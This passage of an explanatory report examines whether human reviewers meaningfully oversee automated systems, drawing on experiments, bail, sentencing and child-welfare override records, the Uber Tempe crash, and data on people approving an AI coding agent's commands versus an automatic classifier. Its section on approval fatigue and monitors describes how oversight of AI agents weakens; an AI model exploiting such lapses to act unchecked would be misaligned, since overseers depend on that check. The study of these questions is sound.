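Automation bias also affects people who supervise a moving machine. A 2026 column in The Straits Times, *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road.

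### Overseers who knew about the bias

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct discriminatory advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. The "applicants" were 528 members of the public. They had earlier added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and chosen how much borrowed money to return in a game, as a stand-in for a loan. The researchers trained models on the results to predict who would do well.

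Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that did. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

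Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, they favoured men and Germans. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy research group, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

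Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better overall grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice. But the advice still reversed the direction of the professionals' gender bias. People can override an AI often and still adopt its biases, so a high override rate does not show that oversight is working. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments from 2020 onwards, Irlenbusch (2026) also finds that the evidence challenges simple accounts of algorithm aversion.

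The researchers had told users of the generic AI about its bias, so ignorance cannot explain their failure to correct it. Pay is a better explanation. The professionals earned more when the applicants they chose did well at the sums or returned more money, but nothing for being fair. Most would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time. Correcting the generic AI's bias could therefore mean giving up money, and nobody had told them how much performance to sacrifice for fairness. The experiment shows that professionals don't reliably correct a known bias on their own initiative, but not what they would do if their employer instructed them to prevent discrimination and judged them on it.

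The experiments are also limited because adding up numbers is a poor substitute for most jobs, and because the professionals chose between applicants with an AI's advice rather than reviewing decisions an AI had already made. The "fair" AI could still have disadvantaged some groups indirectly, since it used income and education.

### What accountability changes

The idea that responsibility makes people more careful with machines goes back to aviation research. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes research in which students and commercial pilots used automated aids in simulated flight tasks. Participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer of the errors that automation causes. But this may be because careful people feel more accountable. In a study of pilots in computerised cockpits, Mosier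 and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Again, only the pilots' own sense of accountability was associated with more checking.

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that the effect of accountability depends on what people are accountable for. Holding participants accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. This may help explain the Joint Research Centre's result, because the professionals in its experiment had a stake in how their applicants performed but not in whether they had treated them fairly.

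Two small experiments also suggest that accountability changes how people work with automated systems. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify targets in simulated combat, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but accountability removed the difference. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021) tested 40 people working alongside an AI and found that accountability made them share more resources, though sharing resources is not the same as catching errors. Both experiments had too few participants to estimate the effect precisely.

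The best recent evidence comes from Shaw and Nave's third experiment, which had 450 participants. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This gave them a reason to care about accuracy, though it did not assign them responsibility. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers more than twice as often as the other participants did, and rejected its right answers less often.

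In the table, d′ measures how well people tell good outputs from bad ones, with each rejection counted as an alarm. The table covers only the questions on which people consulted the chatbot.

| Condition | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no pay or feedback for accuracy | 7.3% | 20.2% | 0.6 |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback for accuracy | 12.4% | 20.0% | 0.3 |
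| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 7.8% | 42.3% | 1.2 |

The rise in d′ means that pay and feedback made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. They still accepted most of the wrong answers.

This design cannot separate the effect of pay from that of feedback, because the same people received both. If feedback accounted for most of the effect, making reviewers responsible will achieve little unless they also learn how their decisions turned out, which many never do. In follow-up interviews, some of the Joint Research Centre's professionals complained that they had no feedback on their own performance or the AI's, and so could not judge the results of their decisions.

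Experience with a bad system does not always teach people to disregard its poor recommendations. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people failed to learn this even after several rounds with the algorithm and an explanation of how it worked.

Accountability can also make decisions worse. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note that people who expect to justify a decision often put in more effort, but may also choose what they think someone else wants. A reviewer might follow an AI's advice because a manager would forgive an error made by following it more readily than one made by overruling it. An experiment registered as *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026) is testing how accountability for an AI's errors, and trust in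 the AI, affect the use of its forecasts. It is due to run until December 2027.

Together, the experiments only modestly support using accountability to make reviewers more careful, but the case for having someone answerable never depended on making reviewers more careful.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

A simple way to make people think for themselves is to hide the AI's recommendation until they have recorded their own. For example, a loan officer would approve or refuse an application, then see the program's score and decide whether to reconsider. Psychologists call designs that interrupt quick acceptance "cognitive forcing functions", and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that they reduce over-reliance.

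Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). With these designs, people relied less on wrong advice than when they simply saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and the designs helped most among people who enjoyed thinking hard. An employer using them might have to overcome resistance from the reviewers who needed them most.

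Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's answer also leaves evidence of whether the AI changed the reviewer's mind. An employer can later count how often it turned a right decision into a wrong one, or the reverse. This can't be counted if the reviewer only approves an answer they have already seen. But the reviewer has to do the whole task every time, which removes most of the time saved by using AI. An employer could limit the extra work by requiring a first judgement only for a random sample of cases and for those with the highest stakes.

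Explaining the AI's reasoning is a less dependable remedy. *Trusting the Tool* cites studies in which explanations increased over-reliance, and others in which they reduced it because checking the AI's output was easier than doing the task alone. In the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average. In their 2026 review, people gained more from AI when it came with explanations, but this doesn't show that the explanations caused the larger gain, because the experiments that included them may have differed in other ways.

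An AI's confidence scores may help only when they separate right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) derives a formula for how accurate a person can be by following the AI when its score is high enough and relying on their own judgment otherwise. Suppose the person is right 70% of the time and knows it. One AI is right 80% of the time, but a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one only 64% of the time. Another AI is right 75% of the time, but its right answers score higher in 92% of such comparisons. By the formula, the person would reach about 81% accuracy with the first AI and 86% with the second, so the less accurate AI helps more. In an experiment where 110 people judged which colour of dot was most common in an animation, better separation improved decisions as the theory predicted.

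Warnings are easier to add than any of these designs. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical context in which warning people about an AI's biases and errors reduced the effect of those biases on their decisions. The Joint Research Centre's professionals were also warned, but the generic AI still swayed them. The results may differ because a medical error is plainly something to avoid, while the professionals could profit from the bias.

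Dividing the work between people and AI might be better than improving the final check. In the 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations of people and AI did better when the two handled different parts of a task. This result, too, is only a correlation. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 review had assigned separate parts of the task in advance.

### Whom people blame, and who they want to decide

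In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to allocate blame for hypothetical accidents in which two drivers shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. Either driver could be a person or a machine. When only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine had both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the person.

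These judgements were about short fictional stories, so jurors who had heard days of evidence might judge differently. Still, the result suggests that adding a human reviewer can draw blame away from a faulty system and the company that made it. A company could benefit from this even if its reviewer caught nothing. The experiment cannot show whether the blame is fair.

Surveys suggest that many people want a human to have the last word. In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey of about 11,000 American adults, 71% opposed employers using AI to make final hiring decisions and 7% were in favour. Most people had not yet used current AI at the time, so opinion may have shifted.

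It is also unclear whether the 71% expected a person to make fewer mistakes or wanted someone who could listen to them and justify a rejection. Researchers could find out by telling respondents that the AI makes half as many mistakes as the human recruiter and asking again. Those who still preferred the recruiter would be expressing a view about authority.

### Experiments on setting the standard

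Almost all of these experiments measure whether people detect errors the researchers already know about. The puzzles, hotel reviews and coloured dots all have right answers, and the researchers decide what counts as success and how much to pay for it. Participants therefore perform the detection role under a standard set by someone else.

An experiment on the authority role would have to let participants choose the standard. Researchers could ask a group of hospital managers, doctors and patients to decide how many missed bleeds are acceptable in exchange for faster scans, and when staff must stop using the tool. They could then show the group disappointing results and see whether it stopped the tool or relaxed the standard. Another group could make the same choices after seeing an AI's proposed threshold, which would show whether automation bias affects value judgements as well as factual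 ones. Researchers couldn't score the choices as right or wrong, but they could measure whether groups were consistent and understood the consequences, and whether patients had any influence on the result.

In the Joint Research Centre's study, researchers asked the professionals which characteristics mattered to them before they made any choices. The AI shifted their decisions, but these preferences influenced the decisions about equally with and without it.

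In interviews, the researchers also asked 13 of the professionals about conflicts between their personal values and an employer's. The professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when their own view of fairness differed. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. Thirteen volunteers can't represent a whole profession, but their answers suggest that if an employer leaves fairness to its reviewers, they may wait for the employer to define it.

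## Records of deployed systems: how people use the power to override

In an experiment, researchers know which of the AI's outputs are wrong because they chose the outputs. In a court or government office, people override a system before anyone knows the right answer, and sometimes nobody ever finds out. Official records and software logs can still show how often people override the system.

An override rate is easy to misread. Suppose an AI agent asks permission to run 10,000 commands, of which 10 are dangerous. One reviewer rejects 300 commands, including all 10 dangerous ones. Another also rejects 300 but catches only one of the 10. Both have an override rate of 3%. A third reviewer rejects only the 10 dangerous commands, and their override rate of 0.1% looks like rubber-stamping even though they made no mistakes.

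Override rates also vary greatly between real systems:

| Setting | How often people depart from the system |
|---|---|
| Bail judges in a mid-Atlantic US city, 2016–2020 | 18% of all recommendations |
| Virginia judges sentencing low-risk offenders, 2016 | 58% of recommendations for an alternative to prison |
| Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, 2016–2017 | 34% of cases the tool marked for mandatory investigation |
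| Users of the AI agent Claude Code, 2026 | 3% of requests for permission to act |

It takes other evidence to tell whether any of these rates is too high or too low.

### Bail judges and the people they detain

A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes free before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in one large city. An algorithm there scores each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommends detaining about 16% of defendants. Judges may overrule it for any reason. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

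A judge might overrule the algorithm because she is more willing than its designers to release people, or because she disagrees about who is risky. To separate these reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared those defendants' misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) with that of the 80% whom the algorithm rated safest. A judge who agreed with the algorithm's ranking but preferred a different cut-off would do exactly as well as the algorithm. In signal detection terms, the comparison measures a judge's sensitivity regardless of her threshold.

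Detained people have no chance to miss court, so no record shows what they would have done if released. The court assigns cases almost at random among the judges on a given shift, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, and some judges release nearly all of them. Angelova and colleagues extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100% to estimate how the whole group would have behaved, and repeated this for different risk scores. Without this extrapolation, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

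An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random, though the margin of error on that figure is wide. On average, the judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points.

The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those people missed court or faced a new arrest. If the judges had released everyone, the estimated rate would have been 14.7%, which suggests that the people they detained were safer, on average, than the people they released. But for every 100 defendants, releasing everyone would have freed 17 more people and led to roughly 1.5 more people missing court or facing a new arrest. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how bad it is to detain someone.

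Some of the judges' poor results may be due more to defendants being unable to pay bail than to the judges' predictions. The study counts these defendants as detained, even though the judge may have meant to release them.

### What the better judges did differently

Better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often. Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who were very likely to do worse than the algorithm with the rest. The two groups also overrode it at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar in the data available to the algorithm.

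The better and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were harsher on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although these facts were weak predictors of risk. They gave too little weight to warnings from court staff, such as reports of a threat to a victim, which did predict misconduct. They also overreacted to unrelated events. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

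A rule that allowed overrides would therefore help with some judges and do harm with most. Letting only the good judges override would be difficult. A judge's performance in the first half of their cases does predict performance in the second, but Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to identify how well an individual judge performs. A court could more easily tell all its judges how the people they released behaved and which facts in the file had predicted their behavior.

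### Bad prediction or different values

The law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which is a good reason to call the weaker judges' departures errors. Angelova and colleagues also checked whether those judges were trying to prevent the most harmful kinds of misconduct. When they weighted each kind by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The more accurate judges also tended to be racially fairer, so the weaker judges were not giving up accuracy for fairness.

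But the judges' release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%, and a comparison at equal release rates cannot show which rate is right. The right rate depends on how much misconduct is worth tolerating to keep people out of jail.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) makes this trade-off explicit for the Public Safety Assessment, another pretrial risk tool. It finds that a judge's decisions were better than the tool's recommendations unless misconduct is considered much worse than an unnecessarily harsh decision. Whether the overrides count as good or bad therefore depends on the relative weight given to these two harms.

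Green is more critical of judges, citing evidence from several US jurisdictions that they often override recommendations to release people, which raises detention rates. Calling this harmful assumes that the extra detentions did more harm than the misconduct they prevented. The result from the mid-Atlantic city is harder to dismiss as a difference in values, because judges there could have detained the same number of people and had less misconduct. Their overrides therefore did harm on average, even if detention and misconduct are given very different weights.

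Judges' own interests may also affect whether they override. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct changed little. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. Albright thinks this may be because judges who follow a recommendation face less blame if the decision turns out badly. If so, override rates may fall only because following recommendations protects judges from blame.

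### Sentencing and the aims a score leaves out

Sentencing judges have several legal aims, including punishment in proportion to guilt, whereas bail judges in that city have only one. In 2002 Virginia introduced a score that predicts whether someone convicted of a drug, theft or fraud offence will be convicted of another felony within three years. The legislature wanted to keep the lowest-risk quarter of these offenders out of prison, so officials set the cut-off to recommend that share for alternatives to prison. Judges could ignore the recommendations.

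*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) tested whether the score influenced judges by comparing people just on either side of the cut-off, who posed almost the same risk but received different recommendations. Those with a low-risk recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges gave fewer than half of all low-risk offenders the recommended alternative. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that introducing the score reduced reoffending.

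Stevenson and Doleac then looked for reasons why judges rejected recommendations. If judges knew things about who was dangerous that the score left out, their departures should have matched a better estimate of risk. The researchers built an alternative score from more detailed data, but it didn't predict which recommendations judges would reject. This is only weak evidence that judges lacked such knowledge, because no database contains everything they learn in court.

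Age was a much better predictor. Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare people under 23 than people 23 or older with the same score and guideline sentence. Youth raises the risk score because young people reoffend more often, but courts have traditionally treated it as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less culpable. Sparing them is a mistake when measured against the score's purpose, but a judge who knows the risk and thinks a 19-year-old deserves another chance has not made a prediction error.

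Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. Young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, instead of the actual 4. In the version of the study published later (Stevenson and Doleac 2024), full compliance would also have reduced incarceration overall. Judges used their discretion to be more lenient with young defendants, but they also sent many low-risk people to prison whom the state had hoped to divert.

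The data also show a racial gap, which is much harder to defend. Among people above the cut-off with the same score and guideline sentence, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to spare Black defendants than white ones. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a similar pattern in Kentucky, where judges ignored lenient bail recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Mercy for the young and harshness towards Black defendants look alike statistically, because each is a gap between groups that the score does not explain. Distinguishing them requires deciding which aims a judge may legitimately pursue.

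Judges seldom have to state their aims. In Virginia, they must give written reasons for a sentence outside the guidelines. But a prison sentence can fall within the guidelines even when the score recommends an alternative to prison, so judges can reject that recommendation without explaining why. The records also list the judge as the decision-maker when someone else may have made the choice. Most felony convictions come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors negotiate many of the sentences, so they hold some of the real authority.

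Judges sometimes can't give an alternative sentence because the programme it requires, such as drug treatment, doesn't exist locally. *Assessing Risk* (2019) reports that in 2016 the share of low-risk offenders who received an alternative sentence ranged from 7% with one Virginia judge to 85% with another. In its survey of judges, 75% rated local treatment programmes as less than adequate or virtually non-existent. Judges gave alternatives that involved no jail in 44% of cases in the areas with the fewest programmes and 71% in those with the most, though areas with more programmes may differ in other ways.

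Other judges paid the score little attention, and one told the researchers, "I also don't go to psychics." Such a judge will still often agree with the score by coincidence, so even a high rate of agreement does not show that anyone is using it.

### Child-protection staff and the wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created something close to an experiment. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, using records of the family's past contact with public services. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home scores 18 or higher, workers need a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The fault made the tool miscalculate some scores, partly because database queries wrongly returned zeros.

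De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The visits supported these choices, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low but for only 15% of the others in that range.

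Once workers had the tool, they investigated more of the highest-risk reports and fewer of the low-risk ones, so they had not simply ignored it. The share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45%.

They were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They corrected for these only in the top range, and even there they investigated 57% of the reports that the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with 66% of all reports with that mark. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations and showed the opposite tendency. The judges discounted recommendations that were too harsh but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences. Perhaps which mistakes people correct depends partly on which they fear more. Hotline workers may worry more about leaving a child in danger, and judges about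 punishing someone too severely.

In this study, a good override is one that brings the decision closer to the correctly calculated score, so the study can't show whether workers were right to disagree with a correct score. The evidence from family visits is also incomplete, because nobody visited the families whose reports the workers dismissed. And since the county investigates about as many reports as it has staff for, a worker may pass over a high-risk family for reasons the score doesn't measure, either because another family needs help more urgently or because someone has investigated the first family recently.

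The workers had unusually good conditions for catching errors. They heard the calls themselves and could look up the original records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were wrong. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether staff who started later would do as well. If an agency stopped training people to decide without the tool, its staff might gradually lose the ability to catch the tool's errors.

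Workers could correct a case by reading the file and compensating for a low score, without realising that the software was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have spotted the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, but that seeing the inputs might also have discouraged them from checking the original records. Somebody still had to examine the whole system, because the tool would otherwise have kept producing wrong scores.

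De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear change in racial disparities after the tool was introduced. Later research on child welfare suggests that workers' overrides may reduce them. As in sentencing, any reduction could come about because workers know the families better or because they are deliberately trying to be fair, and a record of the final decision would look the same either way.

### People who supervise AI agents

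People who supervise AI agents may make hundreds of decisions a day, most of them trivial, while judges and hotline workers make a few about serious matters. Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, used to require approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

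*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of its own agent, found that new users let the agent act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. They may have moved from approving each action (being in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (being on the loop). They may also have given the agent harder tasks, which went wrong more often. The figures alone cannot show which interruptions prevented harm.

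By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so even careful users would approve nearly all of them. The figure also covers only the requests that people saw, and about half of those who used Claude Code from a command line had created rules that let some commands run without asking.

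To measure how well people were checking, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

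Anthropic sells this product and benefits if customers can leave it running for longer. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and approving the command did no damage, so people protecting their own work might be more careful. The announcement omits how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the test, so readers can't calculate its d′. Still, the classifier caught 800 dangerous commands that the testers had approved, while the testers caught only 6 that it had missed.

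Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Anthropic then made the classifier the default for most individual and team plans. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

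Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent asked them to approve, but only 3% of individual actions. Reviewing a plan lets them decide what the agent should try to do, which is closer to the authority role, while reviewing an action mostly means checking for a dangerous command. Users may also reject a plan because they forgot to mention something or changed their minds, so the 39% doesn't measure how good their judgment is. But it does show that people who approve almost every command are not passive about everything.

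Removing the approval requests moves some checking to a later stage. Business customers who adopted the classifier produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). At Adobe and the robotics company Nuro, agents work unattended and engineers review the finished changes. If the number of reviewers stays the same, each has more code to check. The decline from 17% to 5% is a reason to worry about that extra work, but reviewing a finished change is a different task from approving a command, and Anthropic did not test how well engineers do it.

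### Comparing the records with the experiments

The bail study's results are consistent with the main finding of the laboratory reviews, that adding a person tends to make decisions worse when the machine is better at the task. The permission requests fit the evidence on automation bias. In Allegheny County, however, staff resisted wrong scores far better than people in puzzle experiments resisted a chatbot's wrong answers. The staff were experienced, a child's safety was at stake, and they had independent records to check. Experiments in which experts did familiar work also found less automation bias, so the results may differ mostly because of who does the task and what they can see.

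Public scrutiny from elections made judges follow the algorithm more, with little effect on misconduct. This is harder to reconcile with experiments in which accountability made people check automated advice more carefully. One explanation is that voters hold a judge accountable for only one kind of mistake. A crime by someone the judge released may become a campaign issue, but nobody can show that a detained person would not have committed a crime. This would fit the laboratory finding that the effect of accountability depends on what people are accountable for.

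Some results that seem to conflict measure different things. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites a laboratory study in which advice changed people's predictions in 7% of cases and a court experiment in which judges followed recommendations 70% of the time. In most of those court cases, the judges may have been planning to make the same decision anyway. To measure an algorithm's influence, researchers need to know what people would have decided without it, as in Albright's comparison of cases with and without a recommendation.

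## Inquiries and court cases: responsibility without real power

Override records show what reviewers decided in individual cases, but rarely who could have changed or stopped the system. Official inquiries can often find out, because investigators question witnesses and read internal documents. The Royal Commission on Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Such evidence can also show what the people with power over the system knew, how long they had to act and whether they took the blame.

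### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names its concept after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began but chose not to shut down the reactor. Early news reports mostly blamed human error, and a presidential commission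 wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

Another example is the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft manually. As the aircraft began to stall, one pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the ocean four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

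According to Elish, the pilots were blamed partly because of how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that these accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Moral crumple zones are more likely to form just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has examined the system.

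The evidence for this pattern comes from a few famous accidents and how the American press covered them. Elish studies public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. The operators and pilots also made mistakes. The concept describes blame out of proportion to control, so applying it to a case requires estimating how much control the person had.

### Tempe: two to four seconds, or five months

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to take over if the software failed, was in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

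- 5.6 seconds before impact, the car's radar detected Herzberg. The software classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time it changed the label, it discarded its record of her movements, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.
- 1.2 seconds before impact, the software recognised an emergency. It then held back from braking for one second, a delay that Uber had designed to prevent violent reactions to false alarms. It gave Vasquez no alert.
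- 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. Uber had not designed it to brake hard if doing so would only make a crash less severe.
- 0.02 seconds before impact, Vasquez began to steer away.

The software had therefore been tracking Herzberg for 5.4 seconds before it alerted Vasquez, who was responsible for correcting it. But Vasquez did not need the alarm to see Herzberg. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could have avoided the crash. Vasquez had been looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash, and for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers later argued she was looking at a work messaging program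 on a different phone.

Other people had much longer to prevent the death.

| Who | What they could have done | Time they had | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Brake or steer | 2 to 4 seconds, if attentive | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| Supervisors | Watch recordings from the camera facing the driver | The nine months she had worked there | Rarely checked recordings, and apparently never hers |
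| Uber's self-driving unit | Keep a second person in each car, and find a way to keep Volvo's own emergency braking on | About five months after it removed the second person | Relied on one person to intervene |
| State of Arizona | Require companies to apply before testing | More than two years after it authorised testing | Required no application, and suspended Uber's tests eight days after the death |

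The second employee had recorded unusual events on a laptop while the driver watched the road. Uber gave both jobs to the driver in late 2017, which allowed it to run more cars. It also switched off the Volvo's factory collision warning and automatic braking whenever its own software was driving, because Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, which assumed ideal sensors, a car with the factory braking on avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber solved the interference by changing its radar frequency.

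Uber had reason to expect distraction. In the 11 months to February 2018, it had caught 18 drivers breaking its rule against using phones. The NTSB describes prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that seldom fails. Uber's self-driving unit had no dedicated safety manager, so the head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also did that job.

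Uber executives had also received a warning. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in testing operations, emailed the head of the unit and six other executives and lawyers, according to The Information, a technology news site. He wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents" and that some drivers seemed poorly trained. Miller recommended cutting the fleet by up to 85% and stopping tests after every accident, according to the BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident*. He also wanted more than one backup driver in each car and a rule letting junior employees shut down testing, according to The Drive's *Uber Ignored Multiple Warnings Ahead of Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash*. The executives reportedly did not reply, though Gizmodo repeats a claim that Miller's superior promised a review. Miller left the company three days after sending the email.

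As before the Challenger launch in 1986, someone who saw the danger had to persuade others to act on it. Uber was able to stop testing, and did so in every city the day after Herzberg died. It later allowed any employee in the unit to request a suspension of testing, which is weaker than the power to order one that Miller had proposed.

### Who answered for the crash

Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. Polk (2019), the county attorney there, concluded in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, and gave no reasons. The case against Vasquez went back to Maricopa County, where prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued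 that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to deal with complacency as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax oversight. These categories do not rank guilt, because the agency does not assign fault. The law also bars parties in civil damages cases from using its reports as evidence.

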